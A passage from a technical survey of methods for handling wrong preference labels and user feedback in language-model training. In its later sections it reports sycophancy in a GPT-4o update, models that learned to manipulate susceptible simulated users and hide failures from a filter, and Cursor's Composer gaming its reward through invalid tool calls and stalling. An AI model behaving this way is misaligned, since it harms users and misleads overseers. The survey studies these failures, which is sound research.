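| rDPO | 0.85 | 1.65 | 0.10 |
| Exact likelihood | 0.05 | 0.11 | 0.01 |

With clean labels, DPO's push toward the better answer would be 0.10. With wrong labels in the data, rDPO reproduces this value as the small difference between two large pushes. The exact likelihood also pushes toward the better answer, more weakly but with far less variation. DPO and cDPO pull the policy back from the better answer.

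Luo and colleagues compared these losses in simulations with a linear reward whose true parameters they knew. With 30% of labels flipped at random, the error in the estimated parameters, relative to their true size, was 0.73 for DPO, 0.76 for cDPO, 0.44 for rDPO and 0.40 for the exact likelihood. With correct labels, the error was 0.16. Random flips mainly shrink the reward, so the corrections mainly restored its scale. The direction of the parameters determines how the model ranks answers, and the angle between the estimated and true directions averaged 21 to 22 degrees for every method.

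### Estimates for each pair

Noise rates differ between pairs, so several methods estimate reliability pair by pair. *When Human Preferences Flip* introduces FA-DPO, which keeps the exact likelihood but gives each pair its own flip probability ε. A logistic regression predicts ε from the lengths of the two responses, their probabilities under the policy, and their implicit rewards. After a warm-up, training alternates between updating the regression and updating the policy. When the two responses have equal implicit rewards, the pair's weight in the policy update is 0.5 − ε. An ε of 0.1 gives a weight of 0.4, an ε of 0.5 removes the pair from the update, and an ε of 0.8 gives a weight of −0.3, which trains the policy toward the opposite of the label.

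The paper proves that FA-DPO recovers the clean preferences if the estimated flip probabilities are right, and that the regression converges quickly to the right parameters if the policy already predicts the clean preferences. Each proof assumes the other's conclusion, and neither shows that the policy and the regression will correct each other when both start out wrong.

The regression can represent raters who make more mistakes on long answers, but not raters who favor the longer answer. Its only inputs are the average of each feature over the two responses and the size of the difference, which stay the same if the responses are swapped. Biases such as a preference for longer answers therefore stay in the reward.

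Cho, Ahn and Yun (2026), in *PLC-DPO*, sort pairs into three states: clean, flipped and tied. After a warm-up with ordinary DPO, their method takes the margin $d$ for each pair, subtracts the recent average and divides by the recent standard deviation. The result, $z$, determines the weight of each state:

$$q_{\text{clean}} \propto \pi_{\text{clean}}\,e^{z/\tau}, \qquad q_{\text{flip}} \propto \pi_{\text{flip}}\,e^{-z/\tau}, \qquad q_{\text{tie}} \propto \pi_{\text{tie}}\,e^{-|z|/\tau'}$$

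The $\pi$ terms are starting weights, and the temperatures $\tau$ and $\tau'$ control how sharply the weights respond to $z$. If the starting weights are equal and both temperatures are 1, a $z$ of −2 gives the flipped state a weight of 0.96 and the others 0.02 each. The loss is a weighted mix of DPO's ordinary loss, the reversed loss, and a loss for ties that is lowest when the policy favors neither response. If no state stands out, the method falls back on DPO.

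Subtracting the average margin can make a good label look suspicious. Suppose margins have a mean and standard deviation of 1. A pair with a margin of 0.5 then has a $z$ of −0.5, and the flipped state gets a weight of 0.58, even though the policy agrees with the label. The fallback on DPO weakens this correction but doesn't remove it.

The tied state seems to matter less than the other two. On MultiPref, a dataset in which several people judged each pair, the tied state's average weight was 0.081 when raters were unanimous and only 0.100 when most of them called the pair a tie. Cho and colleagues also removed parts of the method one at a time and tested the results on four test sets, which they chose because the trend was clearest there. The average win rate against DPO was 59.0% for the full method, 57.6% without the tied state, 51.6% without the flipped state, and 48.9% without the warm-up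 and the fallback.

RW-DPO, the method of Luo and colleagues, gives each pair a reliability weight $w_i$ between 0 and 1. If $p_i$ is the policy's probability for the recorded label, the likelihood is

$$w_i\,p_i + (1-w_i)(1-p_i)$$

A weight of 1 leaves the label as it is, 0.5 removes its influence and 0 reverses it. If every pair's weight could be set freely, training could discount or reverse any label the model didn't fit, so RW-DPO adds a penalty for moving a weight away from 1. The penalty rises steeply at first and then levels off. As a result, a weight stays at exactly 1 when the model and the label disagree only mildly, and reversing a label completely incurs only a finite penalty. Training alternates between computing the weights with a formula and updating the policy.

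In the language-model experiment, a pair lost weight only if the policy contradicted its label by more than 0.85 standard deviations. With those settings, a contradiction of two standard deviations gives a weight of 0.64, and the strongest possible contradiction gives 0.54. The method nearly ignored the most suspicious labels but never reversed any. ROPO, an earlier method, also weights each pair and can discard a pair but not reverse its label.

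### Losses without a noise model

Some methods limit the influence of badly fitting labels without describing how errors arise. Under DPO, a label's weight in the update is 0.50 when the policy gives the label a probability of 50%, 0.90 at 10%, and 0.99 at 1%. A loss is "redescending" if this weight eventually falls back toward zero as the label becomes less probable, so that training ignores extreme outliers. The exact likelihood with an ε of 0.1 is redescending. Its weights at the same three probabilities are 0.40, 0.40 and 0.07, with a peak of about 0.50 between the first two.

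Hölder-DPO builds the redescending property into the loss, so the developer doesn't have to supply a noise rate. Luo and colleagues note that it also locates suspected mislabels, but that its theory only bounds the effect of outliers and doesn't guarantee that it identifies mislabels correctly. Dr. DPO also works without a noise rate, by guarding against the worst case, but it applies the same rule to every pair.

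SelectiveRM, the method by Pan and colleagues that scores each response on its own, treats training as a matching problem. A frozen model turns each response into a vector, and the cost of matching labeled response $i$ to the prediction for response $j$ is

$$C_{ij} = \lVert z_i - z_j\rVert^2 + \ell(r_i, \hat r_j)$$

where $z$ is the vector, $r_i$ the recorded label, $\hat r_j$ the predicted reward and $\ell$ the prediction loss. A match is cheap if the responses are similar in meaning and the label agrees with the prediction. Ordinary optimal transport, the mathematics of moving one distribution onto another at the lowest cost, would match every label. SelectiveRM matches only a share κ and leaves out the most expensive remainder. If five nearly identical refusals have four "safe" labels and one "unsafe" label, a κ of 0.8 lets the model train on the four.

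The method still requires an assumption about the noise, since κ worked best at about 1 minus the noise rate. With added label errors, SelectiveRM had a mean squared error of 0.063 on HelpSteer's clean test labels, compared with 0.083 for ordinary training and 0.066 for the best competing method. On PKU-SafeRLHF, the errors were 0.057, 0.089 and 0.062, respectively. The vectors in these tests came from an existing reward model, so responses of similar quality may already have been close together. Developers might see smaller gains if they start from a model whose vectors reflect quality less well.

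Pan and colleagues also trained policies on the resulting rewards. Qwen2.5-7B's safety score on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, rose from 0.727 to 0.745, a much smaller improvement than the one in prediction error.

### Experiments with flipped labels

The win rates below are percentages. Each group of rows has its own opponent, so win rates can be compared only within a group. The label flips are random except in the experiments from *When Human Preferences Flip*, where they depend on features of the pair.

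| Experiment | Method | 0% flipped | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luo and colleagues: Qwen2.5-1.5B, UltraFeedback, against two-epoch DPO on clean labels | DPO | 50.0 | 45.9 | 41.7 | 34.5 | – |
| | cDPO | – | 43.9 | 36.6 | 29.9 | – |
| | rDPO | – | 49.4 | 46.6 | 40.0 | – |
| | PLC-DPO | 53.8 | 53.7 | 54.2 | 54.0 | – |
| | RW-DPO | 52.8 | 53.4 | 53.7 | 55.1 | – |
| Cho and colleagues: Qwen2.5-1.5B, UltraFeedback, against one-epoch DPO on clean labels | Dr. DPO | 53.1 | 46.3 | 43.1 | 33.8 | – |
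| | ROPO | 58.8 | 55.0 | 65.0 | 56.9 | – |
| | PLC-DPO | 66.9 | 65.6 | 71.3 | 61.9 | – |
| Cho and colleagues: Qwen2.5-7B, Nectar-60k, against DPO on the same flipped labels | ROPO | 25.9 | – | 56.5 | 69.3 | – |
| | PLC-DPO | 50.0 | – | 56.5 | 72.3 | – |
| *When Human Preferences Flip*: Pythia-1B, HH_Golden, against the starting model | DPO | 87.0 | 34.1 | 30.0 | 21.1 | 26.9 |
| | cDPO | 88.4 | 57.0 | 62.3 | 37.8 | 49.1 |
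| | rDPO | 77.3 | 82.8 | 53.6 | 58.1 | 54.1 |
| | ROPO | 70.5 | 81.2 | 54.3 | 53.5 | 49.2 |
| | FA-DPO | 88.7 | 88.9 | 82.9 | 87.7 | 78.6 |
| *When Human Preferences Flip*: Llama-3.1-8B, UltraFeedback, against the starting model | DPO | – | – | 62.9 | – | 56.1 |
| | FA-DPO | – | – | 65.1 | – | 68.5 |

In the experiment by Luo and colleagues, DPO's win rate falls from 50.0% to 34.5% as the share of flipped labels rises from 0% to 30%, while PLC-DPO and RW-DPO stay near 54%. cDPO does worse than DPO, as its compressed reward gaps would suggest. At 30% flipped labels, rDPO recovers about a third of the drop in win rate, although the researchers gave it the true flip rate.

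The two best methods also beat DPO when no labels are flipped, and with 30% flipped they still beat DPO trained on clean labels. Repairing the flips can't fully explain this. At a flip rate of 30%, 51% of RW-DPO's total correction fell on flipped pairs, compared with 30% of PLC-DPO's, the share expected from random corrections, yet their win rates were nearly the same. Both policies were also worse than DPO at predicting clean test labels, with about 61% accuracy compared with DPO's 65%.

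One possible explanation is that both methods change the policy faster. After one epoch on clean labels, RW-DPO scored 48.8% and DPO 37.8% against the same two-epoch opponent, so a single pass with RW-DPO did nearly as much as two with DPO. The resistance to flips also appeared only in the second epoch. After one epoch, RW-DPO fell to 31.6% at a flip rate of 30%, and PLC-DPO to 32.6%. Comparing policies that had moved equally far from the starting model would help separate the effect of faster change from resistance to flips.

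Cho and colleagues report that PLC-DPO does find flipped labels. With 20% of labels flipped, it gave the flipped state an average weight of 0.47 on the flipped pairs and 0.20 on the rest. They measured these weights during training, whereas Luo and colleagues recalculated them from the finished policy, which may have memorized many of the wrong labels.

The other experiments also have weaknesses. Cho and colleagues tested the 1.5-billion-parameter model on the 80 prompts of the Vicuna set. In a related experiment on that set, PLC-DPO's win rate had a standard deviation of 7 points across three training runs, so ROPO's jump to 65.0% at a flip rate of 20% is probably chance. On Nectar-60k, the opponent was trained on the same flipped labels, so PLC-DPO's rise from 50.0% to 72.3% partly reflects a weaker opponent. ROPO's 25.9% on the original labels shows how much harm a method can do by discarding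 good data.

FA-DPO's large lead on HH_Golden comes from a test that favors it. The researchers used a logistic model of each pair's features to choose which labels to flip, and FA-DPO uses the same kind of model to find the flipped labels. They made the task harder by giving FA-DPO only the length features. Even so, the results show only that FA-DPO can recover a pattern its model can represent, not whether human errors follow such a pattern. HH_Golden is also an easy dataset, on which every method predicted at least 96% of clean test labels correctly.

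### Judges, tuning and natural errors

All the win rates in the table are based on judgments by other models. Luo et al. and Cho et al. used a Skywork reward model as the judge. When Cho et al. compared a reward model from the same family with the original UltraFeedback labels, its preferences differed from 22.9% of them. A policy can therefore score well with this judge by departing from the "clean" labels, even if its training method doesn't correct any flipped labels. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the judge, PLC-DPO's win rate against DPO on the Vicuna prompts was 61.3% instead of 76.9%. On 200 prompts from AlpacaEval 2, it was 56.8%, almost the same as ROPO's 56.5%.

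Tuning can give these methods another advantage. In their simulations, Luo and colleagues chose every method's settings using clean labels, which a developer with a noisy dataset may not have. With 10% of labels randomly flipped, the tuned RW-DPO had a relative error of 0.23, and DPO had 0.36. With RW-DPO's threshold fixed at 0.85, the value used for the language model, its error rose to 0.41, which was worse than using DPO with no correction.

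UltraFeedback's labels come from a language model, so we learn little about human mistakes by flipping them at random. Cho and colleagues also trained on HH-RLHF, which contains natural errors by human raters. There, PLC-DPO won 56.5% of comparisons with DPO, and ROPO won 53.1%. This is the most relevant result for a developer with human data, but the gain is modest. The test also combines wrong labels with poor responses, because many HH-RLHF responses are worse than what the starting model could already write, and every method eventually made the policy worse.

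Systematic errors are harder to correct than random ones. Luo and colleagues simulated them by making label flips more likely for pairs with a certain irrelevant feature, whose values were skewed. At a flip rate of 20%, RW-DPO reduced the error in the reward's direction only from 24 degrees to 22, compared with 9 degrees when the labels were clean. At 40%, every method was off by about 58 degrees or more. RW-DPO's theory partly explains this, because its guarantees require the first DPO fit to point roughly in the right direction. If the flips consistently favor another direction, the method starts there and stays nearby.

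### Correct labels that look wrong

Methods that judge each pair separately treat disagreement between the policy and a label as evidence of a flip. But the Bradley–Terry model expects some careful raters to choose the answer with the lower reward. Suppose the true reward gap is known and random errors reverse 20% of labels. A label that favors the worse answer may be a flip or an honest minority choice:

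| True reward gap | Careful raters who choose the worse answer | Chance that a label for the worse answer is a flip |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 38% | 29% |
| 1.5 | 18% | 53% |
| 4 | 2% | 93% |

For the closest pair, 71% of the labels favoring the less preferred answer record the rater's actual choice. If a method reversed all of these labels, an answer that 62% of careful raters prefer would appear to be everyone's choice. Luo and colleagues prove that no method can avoid this problem with one label per pair. To identify every flipped label among $n$ pairs, a method needs the two answers in each pair to differ in reward by at least about $\log n$. For the 19,852 pairs in their language-model experiment, this minimum gap is about 9.9, and a careful rater would choose the worse answer at that gap about once in 20,000 comparisons. In Wu's experiments with swapped labels, errors on close pairs did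 the most damage, which makes this limit more worrying.

In practice the true gap is unknown, so the method has to rely on a partly trained policy. Some correct labels then look wrong because they reflect something the policy hasn't learned. If a policy strongly prefers a popular myth, a label favoring the accurate answer looks like an extreme outlier, and a redescending loss gives it almost no influence. SelectiveRM could make a similar mistake with two medical answers that are nearly identical, except that one recommends 5 mg of a drug and the other 50 mg. Their vectors may be close together, so their opposite labels look inconsistent even though both are correct. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes correct labels are more consistent with similar examples than wrong labels are.

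The policy's mistakes can then reinforce themselves, because a label with little weight does little to correct the policy. Cho and colleagues tested for this by extending the warm-up from 7% to 30% of training. PLC-DPO separated flipped pairs from the others about equally well with both warm-ups, which suggests that it doesn't depend much on the policy's earliest errors. But the flips were random, so the test doesn't cover subjects on which the policy is consistently wrong.

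RW-DPO often raised false alarms on the language model. With 10% of labels flipped, it flagged 31% of the flipped pairs and 11% of the correct ones. Since there were nine times as many correct pairs, only 24% of the flagged pairs had flipped labels. At a flip rate of 30%, that share was half.

Flags of this quality may be more useful for choosing which pairs to have judged again. With 10% of labels flipped, RW-DPO flagged about 2,540 pairs, including about 610 with flipped labels. Rechecking the same number of random pairs would find about 250. A second rater could also confirm correct labels on hard pairs, which RW-DPO would otherwise down-weight.

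## Ratings from users of deployed systems

Companies that run chatbots collect ratings from their users as well as from paid raters. Users can click thumbs up or thumbs down, or react with an emoji. ChatGPT sometimes shows two responses to the same question and asks the user to pick one, so OpenAI gets a preference pair without paying a rater. A developer can also infer a rating from what the user does next, such as keeping or deleting code that a model wrote. In this section, "reward" means the training score that developers derive from such ratings.

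Users know what they meant by their own questions, while InstructGPT's raters had to guess what other people's prompts meant. Cai and Li (2025) add in *Users as Annotators* that users often know more about the subject than a paid rater would. But the usual checks on raters don't work on users. A platform doesn't choose its users' questions, so it can't insert questions with known answers or make anyone judge the same pair twice. Experts reviewing the labels would have to study a new prompt every time. Users also have no stake in the accuracy of their labels, and someone who wants to get back to work can click either answer.

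Most users never rate anything, and those who do aren't a random sample. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model on "Love" reactions, the heart emoji that users of the Meta AI chatbot can attach to a response. Only about 0.1% of responses got one, so the roughly 100,000 positive examples in the training set, if all different, came from about 100 million responses. Hearts were especially common in recommendations, personal writing and conversations in which people bonded with the chatbot, and users often gave them when saying goodbye. Responses without a heart served as negative examples, so a correct tax calculation could count as a failure if the user didn't react to it.

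### Finding inattentive users with two unequal models

Cai and Li propose a check that needs no known answers. The platform takes the two responses in each comparison from different models, one stronger than the other. Let μ be the stronger model's win rate, meaning the probability that a careful user prefers its response, averaged over prompts. Under the attentiveness model, a user with attentiveness η then chooses the stronger model with probability

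$$P = \tfrac12 + \eta\left(\mu - \tfrac12\right)$$

If μ is 0.9, a fully attentive user chooses the stronger model 90% of the time, and a user who always clicks at random chooses it 50% of the time. A user who chooses it 70% of the time has an estimated attentiveness of (0.7 − 0.5)/(0.9 − 0.5), or 0.5. The calculation uses only the user's choices, not the text of the prompts and responses.

This formula has the same form as the one for gold questions and repeated items, with the informativeness $k$ equal to 2μ − 1. The check is therefore nearly as good as a gold question when one model almost always wins, and useless when the models are equally good:

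| Win rate μ | $k$ | Choices of the stronger model if η = 1 | If η = 0.5 | Standard error of η from 50 labels, if η = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 0.96 | 98% | 74% | 0.13 |
| 0.90 | 0.80 | 90% | 70% | 0.16 |
| 0.74 | 0.48 | 74% | 62% | 0.29 |
| 0.60 | 0.20 | 60% | 55% | 0.70 |
| 0.50 | 0 | 50% | 50% | No estimate possible |

A single user's record is short, so Cai and Li also estimate how attentiveness varies across all users, using the kind of EM loop Dawid and Skene used. Suppose μ is 0.9 and there are two types of user, casual users with an η of 0.2 and attentive users with an η of 0.98. Casual users choose the stronger model 58% of the time and attentive users 89% of the time. The algorithm starts from a guess, say that half the users belong to each type, and calculates the probability that each user is attentive. That probability is 97% for someone who chose the stronger model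 in 40 of 50 comparisons and 0.5% for someone who chose it in 35. The algorithm then averages these probabilities to re-estimate the share of attentive users, and re-estimates each type's η from the choices of the users who probably belong to it.

Cai and Li prove that the estimates approach the true values as the numbers of users and labels per user grow, provided that μ is known. Without μ, the votes aren't enough to determine these values. If every user chooses the stronger model 60% of the time, the users may be fully attentive and the model only slightly better (μ = 0.6, η = 1). Or the model may be better every time and the users may mostly click at random (μ = 1, η = 0.2). Both combinations give a probability of 0.6, so no amount of voting data can distinguish them.

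They solve this by restricting μ to plausible values or estimating it separately from a few tens of comparisons labeled by engineers or language experts. If the true μ is 0.74, though, an estimate from 50 expert labels could easily fall anywhere between 0.62 and 0.86. A user who chooses the stronger model 62% of the time would then have an estimated η anywhere between 0.33 and 1. The ranking of users is more reliable, because a wrong μ multiplies everyone's estimate by the same factor. Even with a poor estimate of μ, a platform could drop the least attentive fifth of its users, but it wouldn't know whether a fifth was too many.

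To test the method, Cai and Li simulated 400 users with up to 50 labels each. They trained policies with DPO, either on all the labels or on those from the 80% of users who seemed most attentive. Across two base models, two sets of prompts and two populations of users, filtering raised the win rate against the starting model by between 1 and 8 percentage points. In one comparison they varied the pair of models that wrote the responses:

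| Models that wrote the responses | μ | Win rate, all users | Win rate, filtered | Win rate, filtered by true attentiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 7B and Qwen 0.5B | 0.98 | 58% | 64% | 67% |
| Qwen 7B and Llama 8B | 0.74 | 60% | 64% | 67% |
| Qwen 7B twice | 0.50 | 59% | 59% | 67% |

The filter had no effect when the models were equal, as the formula predicts. In these simulations, the same Skywork reward model made the attentive users' choices and judged the finished policies. The win rates therefore show that removing random labels brings a policy closer to whatever produced the other labels, but they don't show that real users would like it better. Scores on MMLU (knowledge) and GSM8K (arithmetic), which don't involve the reward model, changed by between −0.6 and 3 points, mostly upward.

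Users also differ in what they ask. Suppose the stronger model wins 95% of comparisons on programming and 55% on poetry, and the two topics are equally common, so μ is 0.75. A careful user who asks only about poetry chooses the stronger model 55% of the time and gets an estimated η of 0.2. Cai and Li suggest grouping users or prompts by topic to avoid this. Grouping wouldn't help a careful user who prefers the weaker model's shorter answers and would still be rated completely inattentive. The platform also has to show people answers from a model it knows is worse, and Cai and Li cite earlier evidence that DPO learns less well from pairs with a very large gap in quality.

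### How few votes change a public ranking

Careless votes also affect public rankings of models, which companies use to evaluate and design new models. On Chatbot Arena, anyone can enter a prompt and vote between two models' answers, and the site ranks the models by fitting a Bradley–Terry model to the votes. In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) looked for the smallest set of votes whose removal would change the top-ranked model. They approximated each vote's influence on the gap between two models' scores, removed the most influential votes, and refitted the ranking to confirm the change.

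| Ranking | Source of results | Removed | Total | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | Users | 2 | 57,477 | 0.003% |
| NBA basketball | Games | 17 | 109,892 | 0.015% |
| Chatbot Arena | A language model | 9 | 49,938 | 0.018% |
| Vision Arena | Users | 28 | 29,845 | 0.09% |
| Webdev Arena | Users | 18 | 10,501 | 0.17% |
| Search Arena | Users | 61 | 24,469 | 0.25% |
| MT-bench | Expert raters | 92 | 3,355 | 2.7% |

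The two votes on Chatbot Arena decided which of two versions of GPT-4 ranked first. In both, the second-place version lost to a much weaker model, ranked 43rd or 45th. Such upsets have a large effect on Bradley–Terry scores. If a model is expected to win 95% of the time, one loss lowers its score as much as 19 wins raise it.

These figures don't necessarily reflect careless voting. The NBA ranking is almost as fragile, even though basketball has no raters, because removing a few results can always reorder two competitors that are nearly tied. The removed votes were also chosen to change the ranking, and removing two at random would very probably change nothing. Huang and colleagues attribute the sturdiness of MT-bench to its expert raters and carefully written prompts. But they also find that rankings are sturdier when the gaps between scores are larger, and MT-bench compares only six models,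 so a clear leader may explain its sturdiness equally well.

Huang and colleagues cite two earlier results on careless and hostile votes. In one, replacing 10% of votes with random ones moved two models by up to five places. In the other, a few hundred manipulated votes out of 1.7 million, or around 0.02%, significantly changed the top of the ranking. Votes aimed at a particular result can therefore distort a ranking far more than the same number of careless ones. If a handful of votes could reorder two models, a developer choosing between them would do better to treat them as tied.

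### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Filtering out careless users helps only if the careful ones rate good responses highly. On April 24, 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, which then had 500 million weekly users. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI had concluded that something was wrong, and it changed the model's system prompt that night. On Monday it began restoring the earlier version, a process that took about a day.

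OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, from April 29, says that the update focused too much on short-term feedback. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), from May 2, says that the update combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data, each of which had looked beneficial by itself. One change added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user feedback probably made the sycophancy worse because it can favor agreeable answers.

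A small change in weights can produce such a shift. Suppose the primary signal scores a candid answer 0.3 higher than a flattering one, and the thumbs signal scores the flattering one 1.0 higher. If the thumbs signal has a weight of 0.2, the candid answer still leads by 0.1, but at 0.4 the flattering answer leads by the same amount. Neither account gives the real weights or the results of training without the thumbs data, so the claim about the role of user feedback still rests on OpenAI's own early assessment.

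Before the release, OpenAI's offline evaluations looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers said that its behavior felt slightly off, but OpenAI's release tests didn't measure sycophancy, and it gave more weight to the evaluation and trial results than to the testers' concerns. Its user trials track thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage. Because users both train and evaluate the model, the trials share the bias of the training signal, and an answer that earns a thumbs up in training by flattering the user will earn one in the trial too.

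Removing careless users wouldn't have corrected this error and could have made it worse. If attentive users prefer the flattering answer 55% of the time, the reward gap is 0.20, as in the earlier example of raters who favor agreement. With an average attentiveness of 0.6, random ratings shrink the gap to 0.12, and a filter that removes them restores it to 0.20. The two-model check might also favor users who have this bias. If the stronger model flatters more, users who enjoy flattery choose it more often and look more attentive.

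After the rollback, OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and treat problems such as deception, hallucination and personality as reasons to block a release, even when user trials look good. It also planned to give more weight to expert testers and, in some cases, to let volunteers try a model early. It kept user feedback as a training signal but promised to weight long-term satisfaction heavily. That may be difficult, since Han and colleagues warn that long-term signals, such as whether a user comes back, can be much harder to predict from a response. Users may also come back because the model flatters them.

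### Training for hearts and targeting susceptible users

Han and colleagues trained three versions of a Llama 3 model to test the effect of training directly on user approval. In every version, the reward gave helpfulness a weight of 0.7 and safety a weight of 0.3. The weight on the predicted chance that a user would give the response a heart was 0, 0.1 or 0.3. In a live test with at least a million prompts per version, users gave 9.7% more hearts to the version with a weight of 0.1 than to the version with 0, and 28% more to the version with 0.3. Users usually give hearts to 0.1% of responses, so a 28% increase means about 28 extra hearts per 100,000 responses.

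In the paper's results, the gain in hearts came with lower scores for both helpfulness and safety, although its introduction describes both as maintained. Helpfulness fell further with the higher weight. The model's tone became bubblier, and strong optimization led it to end conversations with lines like "Bye! Sending Love!", because users often give hearts when saying goodbye.

The reward model predicted user approval accurately, including approval that had little to do with quality. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, which Meta hadn't trained on hearts, its average score had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in hearts from real users. It also gave low scores to some justified refusals, because users rarely give them hearts. Han and colleagues tried to filter such examples out of the training data with a safety classifier, but this hardly reduced the bias, so they relied on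 the separate safety reward to counteract it.

Average approval can also hide harm to a small group. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on thumbs-up and thumbs-down labels from users simulated by other language models. In one setting, these users told a therapy chatbot about a temptation, such as drug use. Users whose descriptions implied that they were gullible or overly dependent on the chatbot approved when it encouraged them to give in, while the others approved of sound advice. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible in this way, the model learned to encourage the harmful behavior in conversations with them and responded appropriately to everyone else.

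Bad labels from 2% of users matter here because the policy can distinguish those users from the rest. If the errors were random, they would hardly matter. Suppose a harmful answer earns one point more than a good answer from susceptible users and one point less from everyone else. Giving the harmful answer to everyone would lower the average reward by 0.96, but giving it only to the susceptible 2% would raise the average by 0.02, and the other 98% of ratings would not offset that gain.

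With 2% of users susceptible, the trained model scored the same as the original on standard benchmarks for sycophancy and toxicity, which don't contain the cues that trigger the harmful behavior. Mixing in safety data, up to 75% of the training set, improved the benchmark scores but did little to reduce the harm in the therapy setting. Using GPT-4o-mini to remove harmful conversations from the training data helped in some settings. In another, where a booking tool failed without the user seeing it, the filter stopped the model from claiming the booking had succeeded. The model instead learned to talk users out of booking, which the filter was less likely to catch.

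Williams and colleagues used simulated users, who may reveal their weaknesses more plainly than real people do. They concede that some of their settings are unrealistic, but argue that the result would occur even if only a small fraction of users rewarded harmful answers. It also held when the descriptions of users didn't call anyone gullible. They point to a concurrent study with human raters, in which RLHF led models to mislead people about whether answers were correct. A policy usually has no information about the paid rater who will judge its answer, so it can exploit only weaknesses that many raters share. A chatbot that stores information about its users has more to exploit. OpenAI reported that memory had worsened sycophancy in some cases, though it had no evidence of a broad effect.

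### Feedback within hours

Developers can now train on user feedback almost continuously. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues (March 2026, according to the online machine-learning course Daily Dose of DS), describes how the company Cursor updates its programming model, Composer. Cursor turns users' responses to the current version into rewards, adjusts the model, tests it for regressions, and releases the result. The cycle takes about five hours. This speed matters because the feedback then applies to the model that Cursor is training, rather than to an older version that behaves differently.

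Cursor mostly measures what programmers do. In a live comparison, the share of Composer's edits that stayed in the user's code rose by 2.28%, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%. Jackson and colleagues give no margins of error, and they say the objective is noisy enough to require large batches of data. A kept edit is probably better evidence of quality than a heart, because users delete code that plainly doesn't work. But they also keep code with mistakes they haven't noticed.

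The policy still exploited gaps in the reward. Composer calls tools to read files or run commands, and Cursor at first discarded any example with an invalid call. Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail. Suppose the reward is 1 for success, −1 for failure and 0 for a discarded example. On a task with a 30% chance of success, attempting it with valid calls has an expected reward of −0.4, which is worse than the 0 from an invalid call. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures. Composer also learned to put off risky edits by asking the user questions, since it received no penalty for code it didn't write. Cursor noticed that the model was making fewer edits and changed the reward.

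Jackson and colleagues argue that live training makes such tricks easier to catch, because real users who need working code complain when they don't get it. They add that this requires a reward that captures what users want. Composer's tricks annoyed programmers and showed up in the monitoring, whereas people who tried the sycophantic GPT-4o mostly liked it. Cursor expects its models to work for hours without supervision, which would make feedback less frequent but let users judge finished work instead of a single edit.

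## Selecting training data by uncertain quality scores

A developer can leave suspect items out of the training data instead of correcting for wrong labels during training. A rater, a classifier or a reward model scores each item, and the developer trains the model only on items that score above a set threshold. Filtering gives every item a weight of 1 or 0, whereas losses that down-weight examples during training also allow values in between. Because the scores are estimates, the filter keeps some bad items and removes some good ones. In this section, "reward" means the training score.

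### Thresholds and filter precision

Suppose 300 of the 1,000 items in a pool are good, and a filter keeps 80% of the good items and 20% of the bad ones. It keeps 240 good items and 140 bad ones, so 63% of what remains is good. This share is the filter's precision. It follows from the odds:

$$\frac{\text{good items kept}}{\text{bad items kept}} = \frac{g}{1-g}\times\frac{\phi}{\psi}$$

Here $g$ is the share of good items in the pool, and $\phi$ and $\psi$ are the shares of good and bad items that the filter keeps. In the example, filtering raises the odds that an item is good from 0.43 to 1.71. The same filter has a precision of 97% on a pool that is 90% good and 17% on a pool that is 5% good, so precision measured on one pool doesn't apply to a pool with a different share of good items.

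A second filter with the same accuracy and independent errors multiplies the odds that an item is good by four again. It leaves 192 good items and 28 bad ones, a precision of 87%. If it makes the same errors as the first filter, it passes all 380 items and adds nothing. If it copies the first filter's result on half of the items and is independent on the rest, the precision is 72%. Two reward models trained on the same preference data probably share many errors, so running both may add little. The drawback of independent filters is that together they discard 108 of the 300 good items.

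The threshold controls this trade-off. Suppose the scores of good and bad items follow bell curves of equal width, with the good items 1.68 standard deviations higher on average. One threshold then gives the filter above. Suppose also that the bad items all mislead training in the same direction. Training on bad items alone would put some estimate 10 points off, and random scatter adds a standard deviation of $50/\sqrt{n}$ when $n$ items remain. The last three columns show the typical (root-mean-square) error for pools of different sizes:

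| Good items kept | Bad items kept | Precision | Error, pool of 100 | Error, pool of 1,000 | Error, pool of 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 48% | 46% | 8.3 | 5.8 | 5.4 |
| 80% | 20% | 63% | 8.9 | 4.5 | 3.7 |
| 50% | 5% | 82% | 11.8 | 4.1 | 1.8 |
| 20% | 0.6% | 94% | 19.8 | 6.3 | 0.9 |

The most lenient of these thresholds is best for the smallest pool, and the strictest is best for the largest. More items reduce the scatter, but only higher precision reduces the bias. The table assumes that the score's errors are random. If a classifier instead overrates long texts, a stricter threshold mostly selects longer texts. Even with random errors, the scores of the selected items overstate their quality, because selection favors items whose errors raised their scores.

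### More labels or more items

A developer can also improve the scores by buying several labels for each item and taking a majority vote. Sheng, Provost and Ipeirotis (2008), in *Get Another Label?*, asked when this is a better use of money than labeling new items. If each of $2N+1$ raters is right with probability $p$, independently of the others, the majority is right with probability

$$q = \sum_{i=0}^{N}\binom{2N+1}{i}\,p^{\,2N+1-i}(1-p)^i$$

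Three raters with an accuracy of 0.7 reach 0.78 together, and three with an accuracy of 0.9 reach 0.97.

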